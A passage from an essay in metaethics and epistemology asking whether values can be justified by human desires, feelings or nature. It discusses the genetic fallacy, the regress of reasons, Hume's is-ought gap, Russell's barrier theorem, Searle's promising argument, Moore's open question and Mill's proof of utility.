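# Can Values Be Justified by What Humans Are Given, or Is Justification Only the Cause of a Belief?

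## Reasons for a value and causes of a value

Whether values can rest on something humans simply start with, such as their desires, feelings or nature, is a question for both metaethics and epistemology. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what makes a belief reasonable. The answer depends a good deal on what one takes justification to be.

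Hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to hurt a stranger for fun. If this belief has no justification, probably no moral belief has any, so it makes a good test case. Someone asked why she believes it might reply that the pain is terrible for the stranger and that her own amusement is worth very little beside it. She might also reply that her parents brought her up to think so. Both replies may be true, but the first is a reason, something that would count in favour of the belief for anyone wondering whether to hold it, while the second is a cause of her belief.

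Justification here means what makes a belief or value reasonable to hold. A causal explanation describes how the belief or value came about, but by itself does not show whether it is reasonable to hold. For example, people can correctly explain what caused their unease about the number thirteen and still think it silly.

A related distinction is between descriptive and normative claims. A descriptive claim is about how things are and leaves open how they ought to be. The stock example, used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, is "The cat is on the mat". A normative claim is about what anyone ought to do, believe or value, and here the term also covers claims about what is good or bad. "Hurting a stranger for fun is wrong" is normative, but "Most people think that hurting a stranger for fun is wrong" is a descriptive claim about morality, because a survey could settle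 it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, illustrated the difference by asking readers to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the vice in it. He wrote that they would find "only certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts".

To call a belief justified is also to make a normative claim, since it concerns what a person may reasonably believe. An account of what caused the belief is descriptive. So anyone who thinks that justification reduces to causes must explain how a descriptive claim can yield a normative one, as must anyone who wants to derive values from facts.

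### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Even people who sharply distinguish reasons from causes give causes some role. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, the epistemologist John Turri describes two jurors who hear the same strong evidence that a defendant is guilty, as in fact he is. One believes he is guilty because of the evidence, the other because he looks suspicious. Both have good grounds for the belief, but only the first believes on those grounds, and only she knows that he is guilty.

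Propositional justification is having good grounds for a belief, and doxastic justification is holding the belief in a justified way. Silva and Oliveira point out in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* that a person can have the grounds without the belief. The same distinction applies to values. Someone may understand how bad pain is for a stranger and yet believe that hurting him is wrong only because an uncle once said so.

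In the survey *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, Korcz reports the usual view that some kind of causal link connects a belief to the reasons for which someone holds it. Korcz adds that this view does not commit anyone to a causal theory of justification. The causal link determines which of a person's reasons her belief is actually based on, but not whether those reasons are good.

Some philosophers conclude from a type of case due to Keith Lehrer, which Turri recounts, that a reason need not cause a belief in order to be its basis. In these cases, someone believes something for a bad reason and later finds a good reason, which he recognises as good, but the bad reason alone still sustains his belief. These philosophers judge that he now has knowledge. Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, goes further and disputes the assumption that a justified belief must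 rest on its grounds at all. Turri argues instead that a belief can be held for good reasons and still be unjustified. Suppose a juror reasons from the fingerprints and the eyewitnesses, but takes them to be strong evidence only because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief is unjustified because she uses her good reasons badly.

### The genetic fallacy

Logic teachers warn their students against judging a belief by where it came from. They call this mistake the genetic fallacy, from "genesis". Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel in 1934, and relates it to Hans Reichenbach's distinction, from the same decade, between discovering a theory and justifying it.

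Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, found that some textbooks count any verdict drawn from a belief's origin as a genetic fallacy, while others count only rejections. Klement's example is a politician who takes up a position on gun control because a study showed that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive is no evidence that the position is wrong, just as her courage would be no evidence that it is right if she had taken it up even though it hurt her campaign. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of people who object to smoking bans because the Nazis had one. The history is irrelevant because the evidence that smoking is harmful does not depend on the Nazis.

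The origin of a belief can be evidence that it is true. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because she saw it there, in daylight and from a few feet away, her having seen it is excellent evidence that she is right. Klement points out that origins are usually much weaker evidence that a belief is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from the toy may show that the believer has no justification, but it doesn't show that she is wrong. The origin would be evidence against her belief only if her method were wrong more often than right, and such methods are rare.

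A moral belief is not false just because someone got it from their upbringing. But learning where the belief came from might take away their justification for holding it, which is what philosophers try to show with debunking arguments. These arguments are very old. Srinivasan's first example is Xenophanes, who remarked before Socrates that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses.

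### The regress of reasons

Suppose, then, that the believer gives only reasons and doesn't mention her parents. She says that hurting the stranger is wrong because it makes him suffer for no good purpose. If asked why that is wrong, she may say that suffering is bad and nobody should add to it needlessly. We can then ask why anyone should accept that.

Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), recorded the later Greek sceptics' account of where asking for reasons can lead in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. The chain of reasons may go on forever, with each proof needing another. It may be circular, with the disputed claim used to support its own proof. Or it may stop at something the speaker just assumes. Sextus thought that in each case the inquirer had to suspend judgement.

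He objected most strongly to bare assumption. If a man earns belief merely by assuming something, then someone who assumes the opposite is "no less worthy of credence". And if assumption could support anything, he could simply assume the disputed conclusion without arguing for it.

The moral version of the argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002), goes by elimination:

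- A moral belief gets its justification either by inference from other beliefs or without any inference, and the sceptic denies that it ever does so without inference.
- An inference to a moral conclusion needs a moral premise. Purely descriptive premises are not enough, and premises about, say, rationality only seem to do the job when some moral assumption has slipped in with them.
- The moral premise needs justification in its turn, which leaves a circle or an endless chain.
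- Neither of those justifies anything, so nobody is ever justified in any moral belief.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Infinitists accept the endless chain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they hold that no reason may contain the claim it supports and that every reason needs a further one behind it. Coherentists accept something like the circle, and hold that a belief is supported by fitting into a coherent body of beliefs. The usual objection is that any belief, however ridiculous, fits into some coherent body of beliefs. Contextualists allow the chain to stop wherever the people in a given setting do not ask for an argument, but the sceptic replies that social settings are often corrupt.

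Disagreement is a problem for the remaining view, that some moral beliefs need no support from other beliefs. In the Stanford entry's example, Louise thinks eating meat is wrong, Thelma thinks it is not, and each knows the other's view. If neither can give any reason for her view, it is hard to accept that both are justified in keeping it. This is Sextus's complaint again, since each assumes the opposite of what the other assumes.

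### What could count as given

A chain of reasons can end in something other than a belief. Sparks (2018), in *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*, uses "immediate justification" for the support a belief gets from something other than further beliefs, and experience is a traditional candidate. If a woman believes it is about to rain because she felt a cold drop on her neck, we can ask for her reasons for the belief, but it makes no sense to ask for her reasons for feeling the drop.

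The given is whatever a person starts with and did not reason her way to, when she or someone else offers it as support for other beliefs or values. Ending a chain of reasons there does not look arbitrary in the way that ending it at a bare assumption does. Sextus objected that anyone could assume the opposite of a bare assumption, but nobody can simply decide to enjoy being burned, or to hear a scream as pleasant. Still, the fact that a person cannot help starting somewhere does not show that it is a good place to start, and another person may be equally unable to help starting somewhere else.

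Writers use the word for at least four things, and the belief about the stranger comes out differently with each:

- Desires. The believer wants not to be hurt and, like most people, wants others not to suffer either. She offers these wants as the ground of her judgement.
- Perceptions and feelings. She sees someone tormenting a stranger and it strikes her as wrong, or fills her with horror, before she has thought about it at all.
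- Human nature. People are creatures who feel sympathy and cannot live without one another. On this view cruelty goes against the kind of life they have, whatever a particular person happens to want or feel.
- Facts independent of human minds. Hurting the stranger would be wrong even if nobody had ever wanted, felt or thought so.

The different things that might count as given are easy to confuse. Someone who shows that people everywhere recoil from cruelty has learned something about human nature, but she has not yet found a moral fact that would hold even if there were no people. Such independent facts also fit the definition of the given less well than the other candidates do. A person already has her desires and feelings, but she would have to discover an independent fact, so it counts as something she starts with only if she can grasp it directly.

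### Obert and Subhan

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Is Morality Given?* (2008), packed most of this dispute into a short dialogue. Subhan argues that morality is a matter of preference, and Obert that it is not. Yudkowsky disowns both of them in a note at the top, and says that they stand for different sides of questions he hopes to answer. (His own answer to the regress, which has to do with examining one's starting points from within, came in other essays.)

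Subhan asks how a universe in which murder is wrong differs from one in which it is right, and what evidence Obert has that he lives in the first. Obert has no theory. He believes that murder is wrong because it seems wrong, just as a hunter-gatherer believes that the sky is blue because it seems blue, without knowing what the sky is or how he sees it. This is a fair reply to the demand for a theory, since people knew the colour of the sky long before they knew any optics. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because optics eventually explained how light from the sky produces the appearance of blue, while Obert has no similar explanation of how the wrongness of murder produces the appearance of wrongness.

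Subhan then introduces the Space Cannibals, an alien species descended from carnivores. They take their promises and oaths seriously, but they think killing is fun, and when one of them faces execution for a traffic offence, the others bid for the right to tear out his throat. No fact or argument would ever persuade them that murder is wrong. Obert says they are mistaken, but when Subhan asks which step of their reasoning is wrong, Obert can only guess that "they've got a bad axiom".

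The example of the Cannibals supports a weaker conclusion than Subhan wants. Whether an argument would change someone's mind is a causal question, and a man's being too drunk to follow a proof is no evidence against it. But the Cannibals have no such impairment, and they can know everything there is to know and remain unmoved. They are the people Sextus had in mind, who assume the opposite and cannot be called careless for it.

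Subhan next reverses the case and asks whether humans could be the ones who are hopelessly wrong, unable even in principle to see that murder is right. If that is impossible, Subhan says, then the human constitution settles what is moral after all. If it is possible, Subhan asks how this supposed morality differs from a stone tablet that someone has dug up, with "Thou Shalt Murder" written on it and no justification attached. Nobody would feel bound by the tablet. Yudkowsky made much the same challenge in his own voice in *Could Anything Be Right?*. The challenge applies most strongly to independent facts, because the further such facts are from anything humans could perceive or care about, the harder it is to say why anyone should heed them.

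Obert's best argument is that if someone gave him a pill that made him prefer to commit murder, murder would still be wrong. Subhan has already pointed out that an Obert who wanted to kill would declare, with the same confidence, that the murder was right and that no change in his wants could make it wrong. Obert answers that he would then be in error. The example does show that people who call something wrong do not just mean that they dislike it at the moment; they judge the man who has taken the pill by the standards they hold now. It does not establish whether those standards rest on anything beyond their present preferences.

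In the dialogue, "given" means independent of anyone's preferences. Other writers use it for what human nature supplies, which is close to the opposite. Subhan, who opposes a "given" morality, wants to trace morality to human nature, so a reader who assumes the other sense will mistake each speaker's position for the other's.

Obert and Subhan part without agreeing on whether a given fact can justify a value or can only explain why someone holds it, a question that applies to all four kinds of given. A further question is whether a justification is anything more than the right sort of causal origin. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky remarks that the textbook warning against this fallacy seems strange at first, because it is hard to see what besides its causes could make a belief systematically reliable. People who cannot work out a chess position trust a computer's move because they understand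 how the program searches for it. Perhaps, then, the believer who talks about her upbringing and the believer who talks about the stranger's pain are not doing such different things.

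## Whether a value judgement can be deduced from facts

The sceptic's argument about the regress of reasons relies on the claim that nobody can infer a moral conclusion from descriptive premises alone. If that is right, nobody can infer a value judgement from a description of a person's desires, feelings or nature without adding a premise that already contains one.

Philosophers usually trace the claim that a value judgement cannot be deduced from facts to a single paragraph of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume writes that moral philosophers begin by arguing that God exists or making remarks about human affairs, using "is" and "is not". Then, suddenly, every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not" in it. Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thinks it matters a great deal, because an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation". He wants them to explain how they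 can deduce it from sentences of an entirely different kind, which to him "seems altogether inconceivable".

The thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion is now called Hume's Law. (Premises entail a conclusion if it cannot be false when they are all true.) Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, takes Hume to be making a point about logic. Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh taught that a valid conclusion contains no new matter and only rearranges the terms of the premises, so an "ought" that is missing from the premises cannot appear in the conclusion. Hume needed this point to show that reason alone cannot prove any moral truth. He thought he had already shown that no substantive moral truth is self-evident, but someone might still hope to deduce one from self-evident truths that are not moral.

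Definitions, as well as logic, can connect a premise to a conclusion. Pigden's example is the inference from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". Its form alone does not make it valid, since "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form. Adding the premise that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition, makes the inference formally valid. A bridge premise is an added premise that links a descriptive claim to a normative conclusion. To get from "this hurts the stranger and does nobody any good" to "this is wrong", we could add that it is wrong to hurt people when it does nobody any good. That bridge premise is itself a moral claim, and the sceptic will ask what justifies it. A bridge premise that was true by definition would need no further moral support.

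Pigden reads Hume as thinking that he could deduce value judgements from facts. Hume defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and he drew conclusions about people's duties from facts about what they approve of. Pigden replies that the definition is false, because an informed and impartial spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue.

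### Prior's tea-drinkers

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published counterexamples to Hume's Law that use nothing but elementary logic. Pigden sets out the best known of them in his 2025 review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*. It consists of two arguments:

- Tea is a common drink in England. So either tea is a common drink there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
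- Tea is not a common drink in England. Either it is a common drink there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. An "either-or" sentence is true if at least one half is true, and when a true one has a false half, the other half must be true. If the "either-or" sentence about tea and New Zealanders is normative, then a plain fact about English habits entails a normative sentence. If it isn't, then two descriptive premises entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. In both cases, descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion.

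Prior's arguments are valid, so anyone who wants to keep Hume's Law has to state it more carefully. Still, it is hard to believe that he has found a way to get values from facts. Suppose someone accepts the "either-or" sentence only because she knows that the English drink a lot of tea. To reach the conclusion about New Zealanders, she would have to learn that the English do not drink much tea, and she would then lose her reason for accepting the sentence.

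### Russell's barrier theorem

Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021), observes that Hume's Law is one of several barriers to entailment, which are theses that premises of one kind never entail conclusions of another. Two others are that claims about particular things never entail a claim about all things, and that claims about the past never entail a claim about the future. Few people dispute these barriers, yet Prior's kind of trick works against them too. From "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge discussion society) it follows that either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were. No one thinks this shows how to generalise from particular cases. Russell therefore looked for one statement of the barriers that would survive all such tricks.

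The universal barrier is the easiest to follow. Logicians test arguments with models, which are miniature worlds that specify what exists and what is true of it. Pigden illustrates Russell's idea with a model that contains only two Cambridge spies, Burgess and Maclean, both of whom fled to Russia. In this model, it is true that all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia. If we add Blunt and Cairncross, who stayed in Britain, it is still true that Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia, but false that all the spies did. The particular claim therefore does not entail the general one.

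For Hume's Law, Russell changes the norms and keeps the population the same. Each of her models contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and at least one of which is "superb". "It ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* holds in every superb world, and "it is permissible that *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one. A shift of a model keeps all the worlds and everything that happens in them, but may change which worlds are superb.

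On Russell's definition, a sentence is normative if it is true in some model and false in a shift of that model. Otherwise it is descriptive. For example, a model might have two worlds, the actual one, in which somebody hurts a stranger for fun, and another in which nobody does. If only the harmless world is superb, the sentence "It ought to be that nobody hurts the stranger" is true. If we shift the model so that only the cruel world is superb, that sentence becomes false, so it is normative. "Somebody is hurting the stranger, and he is in pain" is true both before and after the shift, so it does not entail that it ought to be that nobody hurts him, for the same reason that facts about Burgess and Maclean do not entail anything about all the spies.

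This test does not depend on whether a sentence contains the word "ought". Russell counts "Either people ought to vote or it is not the case that they ought to" as descriptive because it is true in every model, so no shift can make it false.

The theorem applies to any set of premises Γ and any conclusion φ:

A set of descriptive sentences Γ does not entail a normative sentence φ unless φ is true in every shift of every model of Γ.

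A model of Γ is a model in which all the premises are true. If the exception does not apply, some model of Γ has a shift in which the conclusion is false. The premises are descriptive, so the shift leaves them true. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Prior's inference from tea-drinking to the "either-or" sentence falls under the exception. The "either-or" sentence is normative because its truth depends on the norms in a model where the English do not drink much tea. But in any model where they do, the half about tea keeps it true whatever the norms are. The argument concluding that New Zealanders ought to be shot is not a counterexample either, because its premises taken together are already normative. They are both true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, and a change of norms can make that false.

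Mavrodes's 1964 counterexample is harder to dismiss as a trick. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so a bystander ought to save two drowning swimmers only if she can save both. If she can't, then it is not the case that she ought to save both. This conclusion about her duties follows from a premise about her strength and the distance between the swimmers.

Russell rejects the reply that denying a duty is not a normative claim, because the same principles also yield an argument that contains no denial, namely that whatever is bound to happen is permissible. She accepts that Mavrodes's argument is valid and says it falls under the exception. The superb worlds must be possible worlds, so if there is no possible world in which the bystander saves both swimmers, there is no superb world in which she does, whichever worlds are superb.

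Russell also finds this exception at the barrier between sentences with words such as "I" and "here" and sentences without them. She adapts a story by the philosopher David Lewis about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, and only one throws thunderbolts. Each god knows every truth that can be stated without "I" or "here", but neither can deduce "I am the one who throws thunderbolts". Yet if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain", because that is true whichever god is speaking.

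Russell's exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. If descriptive premises entail a conclusion, then every shift leaves the premises true and so must leave the conclusion true as well. In a sense, then, she has protected the theorem by exempting everything that could refute it. But we still learn from the theorem that the conclusions of these arguments hold whatever the norms are, so long as the facts stay the same. For example, the bystander has no duty to do the impossible by human standards or by those of Yudkowsky's Space Cannibals. Humans and Cannibals differ on whether it is wrong to kill for fun, and neither side can settle the question by deduction from facts that both accept.

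### Rival proofs and Pigden's review

Pigden and Gerhard Schurz had each proved a version of Hume's Law before Russell did. Pigden's 1989 proof starts from the old idea that you cannot get out of an argument what you did not put in. If a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. Prior's tea-drinking premise also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden says that nobody can derive substantial conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, and that no one infers from this that hedgehogs are outside the realm of fact.

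His proof works only if "ought" is not a logical word. Schurz's 1997 proof allows that there may be a genuine logic of "ought", and concerns whatever comes after the word. If descriptive premises entailed that we ought to smite the godless, they would equally entail that we ought to smite the godly, so the conclusion could not guide anyone. But Schurz has to assume that the axioms of the logic include no bridge principles linking "ought" to "is", and he has to start with a list of normative words. Russell objects to the list because people who disagree about Hume's Law often disagree about which words belong on it.

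Russell's first attempt, made with Restall in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), had a different fault. It counted a sentence as normative only if every model in which the sentence is true has a shift in which it is false. Prior's "either-or" sentence is neither normative nor descriptive by this test, so their theorem did not apply to it. Russell's later definition requires only one such model.

Pigden, who has a rival proof, reviewed Russell's book in November 2025. He called it "a major contribution to metaethics and philosophy of logic" and judged that it had solved the technical problems of the earlier version. He also has criticisms, but is withholding them until more philosophers have read the book.

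He also warns against concluding from the theorem that value judgements state no facts and are neither true nor false, as some philosophers have concluded from Hume's Law. Nobody can deduce values from facts for essentially the same reason that nobody can deduce the future from the past, and hardly anyone concludes that claims about the future are not really true or false. So in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Subhan could not cite Hume's Law as evidence that morality is a matter of preference, and Obert could accept the law and still hold that murder really is wrong.

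### Searle's promise

The best-known attempt to get an "ought" from an "is" uses definitions as well as logic. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from something a tape recorder could pick up:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
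5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle gets from the words to the promise by adding the premise that the circumstances are right. Jones and Smith are both conscious and speak English, and Jones is not joking, acting in a play or under hypnosis. These are matters of fact, and saying the words in such circumstances is promising. The promise leads to an obligation because promising means placing oneself under one, which is how a promise differs from a statement of intention. Searle's last two steps are that someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under one, and that people ought to do what they are under an obligation to do. He qualifies both steps with "other things being equal" because Smith might let Jones off, or Jones might have a more urgent use for the money.

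In an early objection to the qualification, Thomson and Thomson argued in 1964 that to say other things are equal is partly to say that Jones has no weightier duty, which looks like a moral premise. Searle had already replied that nobody has to make a value judgement unless someone actually gives a reason against paying. He added that he could move the qualification into the conclusion, so that Jones ought to pay if other things are equal. Pigden, who rejects the derivation on other grounds, agrees that a qualified conclusion would be enough, since a conditional duty is still a duty.

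Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, raises a more damaging objection about the institution of promising. He distinguishes reporting how a group uses a word from using the word oneself without reservation. An outsider can check that a man meets the descriptive conditions for "infidel" and say that he is what these people call an infidel, without accepting the condemnation that comes with the word. In the same way, someone could say that Jones has done what people who accept promising call promising. Flew concedes that it would be perverse to stay out of an institution that no tolerable society could do without, but maintains that the "ought" follows only for someone who has accepted the institution, and accepting it is a commitment to a value.

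Searle answers that objections like Flew's confuse two questions. One is whether we should have the institution of promising, which people can ask from outside it. The other is whether one ought to keep one's promises, which, asked from inside the institution, is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides.

If that were so, nobody who understood promising could deny that promises bind, other things being equal. Pigden points out that William Godwin denied it in 1793. Godwin argued that a promise makes no difference to what a man ought to do. If he has promised to do something just, he ought to do it because it is just, and if he has promised to do something unjust, he ought not to do it. This view is eccentric, but Godwin understood what a promise was.

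Pigden also draws a parallel with duelling, a custom that has died out. In 1829 the Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of scheming to bring in "Popery", and refused to apologise. Wellington challenged him to a duel. By the rules of duelling, a gentleman in Winchelsea's position had to fight or apologise. If Searle's argument is valid, an exactly similar one proves that Winchelsea ought to have fought or apologised. Yet some people at the time understood the word "challenge" and still thought duelling barbarous.

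Searle answers that nobody can have an obligation without having in some sense consented to it, and that Winchelsea had not consented. Pigden replies that people throughout history have believed themselves bound by duties they never agreed to, such as those to their parents. Hume made the same point about subjects and their kings.

According to Pigden, the facts entail only that Jones ought to pay by the rules of promising. Similarly, a chess player whose king is in check ought to get out of check by the rules of chess. Butchard and D'Amico (2018) still defend Searle in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, and they stress his idea of constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess create check. But such rules give people duties only within the activity. To conclude that Jones morally ought to pay, we also need the premise that people morally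 ought to do what the rules of promising require. Godwin's example suggests that this bridge premise is not true by definition.

### Moore's open question

Choosing a different definition from Searle's may not help, because G. E. Moore had already argued that no definition of "good" could work. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore tests the suggestion that "good" means "what we desire to desire". Suppose we desire to desire A. We can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. If the definition were correct, the question would only be whether the desire to desire A is one of the things we desire to desire. Moore thinks that nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind.

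Moore makes the same argument about pleasure. Someone who asks whether pleasure is good is not asking whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore allows that everything we desire to desire may be good. But because we understand what it would mean to doubt this, he concludes that "good" and "what we desire to desire" stand for two different notions. The same test can be applied to any definition of "good", "right" or "ought".

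However, a correct definition need not be obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes one objection, that Moore's argument relies on the "paradox of analysis", the puzzle that a successful definition ought to seem uninformative. If Moore were right to expect this, philosophers could never learn anything by analysing a concept. But a competent speaker may use a word correctly all her life without being able to define it, so a correct definition may still leave her with a question that feels open.

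Other critics accept that no definition of "good" will do but deny that this matters. Someone can understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water is H2O, which chemists had to discover by investigation. Perhaps goodness is likewise a natural property that moral and scientific words pick out through different concepts. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* notes that Moore did not sharply distinguish concepts from properties. His argument is much stronger if we take it to be about concepts.

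The comparison between "good" and "water" faces its own objection. Philosophers often imagine a Twin Earth where the rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of something else, "XYZ". Many say that this liquid is not water, because "water" refers to the stuff in our own rivers. *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* (2006) describes the corresponding case for "good" as a possible world in which an act has everything that plays the part of making acts good, but is not truly good, because the underlying natural property differs from the one that plays that part here. The post calls this absurd. If that is right, "good" does not pick out a hidden natural property in the way that "water" does.

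It is also unclear how anyone could discover which natural property goodness is. Chemists could analyse water because they had samples that everyone agreed were water. To do the same for goodness, investigators would need samples of good things, which they could not choose without making value judgements. So even if goodness were identical to some natural property, they could not start from facts alone.

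McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential current defenders of Moore's argument connect it with the practical role of moral concepts. A person who decides that an act would be good normally considers that relevant to whether to do it, but she can learn that the act has some natural property and still wonder what to do. Those who identify goodness with a natural property find this difference hard to explain.

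### Definitions, dependence and evidence

Russell's theorem is about logic, so it does not rule out a definition that links facts to values. Analytic naturalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* calls it, is the view that such a definition exists and that moral claims mean the same as certain highly complex claims in the natural sciences. The failures of Hume's definition of virtue and Searle's account of promising count only against those two proposals. A complex enough definition might go unnoticed for a long time, but until somebody produces one, nobody can use it to justify a value by pointing to a fact.

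The theorem also does not show that values are independent of facts. Most philosophers accept that if two acts are exactly alike in every descriptive respect, one cannot be wrong and the other right. *What is Moorean Non-naturalism* describes a stronger view, on which descriptive properties fully constitute normative ones without being identical to them, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. On such a view, the stranger's pain, together with the rest of the facts, could make it wrong to hurt him. Pigden thinks this kind of dependence is compatible with Hume's Law. The conditional "if the facts are like this, then the act is wrong" may be necessarily true, but it is not a truth of logic, so nobody can deduce the wrongness from the facts alone. Someone can also be sure that the wrongness depends on the facts without knowing which ones.

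Most good reasons are not deductive. A thousand black ravens are good evidence that all ravens are black, and past sunrises are good evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, though neither entails the conclusion. If Hume's Law is the same type of barrier, as Russell argues, then a fact might support a value judgement without entailing it. Someone who sees a man in agony and concludes that she ought to help him does not seem to be reasoning badly, even if she has no general principle in mind. The sceptic about the regress of reasons can use Russell's theorem only against deductive inferences, and needs another argument against non-deductive ones.

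Defenders of non-deductive support must also explain how facts can be evidence of values. Seeing black ravens is evidence that other ravens are black only if the ravens we have seen are a fair guide to the rest. Likewise, something about people, such as what they want or what horrifies them, would have to be a fair guide to what is good or bad. John Stuart Mill thought that desire was such a guide, and that the only evidence anyone could give that a thing is desirable is that people actually desire it.

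## Human desires as the starting point

### Mill's proof

Anyone who wants to ground values in desire has to get from "people want X" to "there is reason to pursue X". Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), accepted that nobody can prove a first principle by reasoning. For first principles about matters of fact, people can appeal to their senses, so he asked which faculty could do the same for ends, the things worth pursuing for their own sake. His answer was desire. He thought that just as we can show something is visible only by pointing out that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Since each person desires their own happiness, he concluded that happiness is desirable.

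In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that Mill was wrong to treat "desirable" like "visible", and wonders how Mill missed so obvious a mistake. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what people ought to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. Seeing something proves that it is visible, but desiring something proves only that people can desire it. They can desire things they ought not to, such as tormenting a stranger.

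Some of Mill's defenders think he needed only a claim about what people are able to desire. Boone (2025), in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, describes James Seth's 1908 reading, on which people ought to desire only what they are able to desire. If they can desire nothing but happiness for its own sake, then only happiness could be desirable as an end. This reading relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is also why the bystander had no duty to save both swimmers. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, points out that this gives Mill no positive argument that happiness is good. It rules out everything else as an end, but it leaves open the possibility that nothing is good at all.

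Sayre-McCord prefers to take Mill's word "evidence" seriously. Someone who sees a tomato as red has evidence that it is red, although "red" does not mean "looks red to her". If desiring something is like seeing it as good, then desire can be evidence of value without defining it, and Moore's charge of equivocation misses. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out an argument of this kind with the missing premises filled in:

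1. People desire their own happiness as an end.
2. Whatever people desire appears good to them in some way. (Philosophers call this the guise of the good.)
3. The way things appear is normally some evidence of how they are.
4. So there is some evidence that people's own happiness is good as an end.

The first two premises are about psychology. The third is normative, because it concerns what people have evidence for and so what it is reasonable for them to believe. It is modest, since it mentions neither happiness nor morality, and most people accept it for sight and hearing. But it is still a bridge premise, and someone who doubts that desires track anything will accept it for colours but not for values.

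On Sayre-McCord's reading, Mill's argument also starts from something evaluative. The evidence is what the person experiences, that happiness looks good, and not the psychological fact that she experienced it. Sayre-McCord thinks Mill argued this way because he understood that evaluative conclusions need evaluative premises. If so, Mill never tried to break Hume's Law, since he started from how things look to people who already want them.

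The second premise has apparent counterexamples, some of them from Mill himself. He described people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off, though the fall does not look good to them in any way. Orsi answers that these people are still averse to falling, but a vivid idea has overpowered the aversion. He concedes that other evidence could outweigh the appearance that happiness is good, and that the argument does not establish Mill's claim that desire is the only evidence of value. For example, even if nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might be other evidence that it was bad.

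Boone defends desire as a fallible faculty of moral perception. Someone who discovers that her selfish desires reduce the general happiness corrects them, as she might look again at something she had only glimpsed. However, a person who doubts her eyes can also touch the object, measure it or check what optics predicts. In Boone's example, she corrects the selfish desire using her knowledge that happiness is good, which also comes from desire. Yudkowsky's Space Cannibals still see killing as good when they reconsider it. If desire is evidence, the Cannibals have evidence too, and people who think the Cannibals' desires are misleading need a reason other than their own desires.

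Mill also had to argue from each person's happiness to everyone's. He wrote that each person's happiness is a good to that person and that the general happiness is therefore a good to all persons together. F. H. Bradley mocked this by saying Mill had argued either that everybody desires their own pleasure and therefore desires their own pleasure, or that everybody desires their own pleasure and therefore desires everybody else's.

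Sayre-McCord finds a better argument by asking what looks good to someone who wants a piece of cake. Usually the cake itself looks good, and getting it looks good because it is a way of getting something good. If happiness is like this, a person who wants to be happy sees happiness as good, and sees her getting it as good for that reason. She is then committed to thinking the stranger's happiness is good too. But if what looks good to her is that *she* should be happy, she isn't committed to any view about the stranger's happiness. Sayre-McCord supposes that Mill tacitly assumed nobody has such possessive desires, and thinks it would be tricky to settle whether anybody does.

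On another reading, Mill did identify the desirable with the desired. Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, takes the two words to be synonymous where a chain of justification ends. The step from "desired" to "desirable" that Moore attacked is then valid, because its conclusion restates its premise, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the things people desire are worth having.

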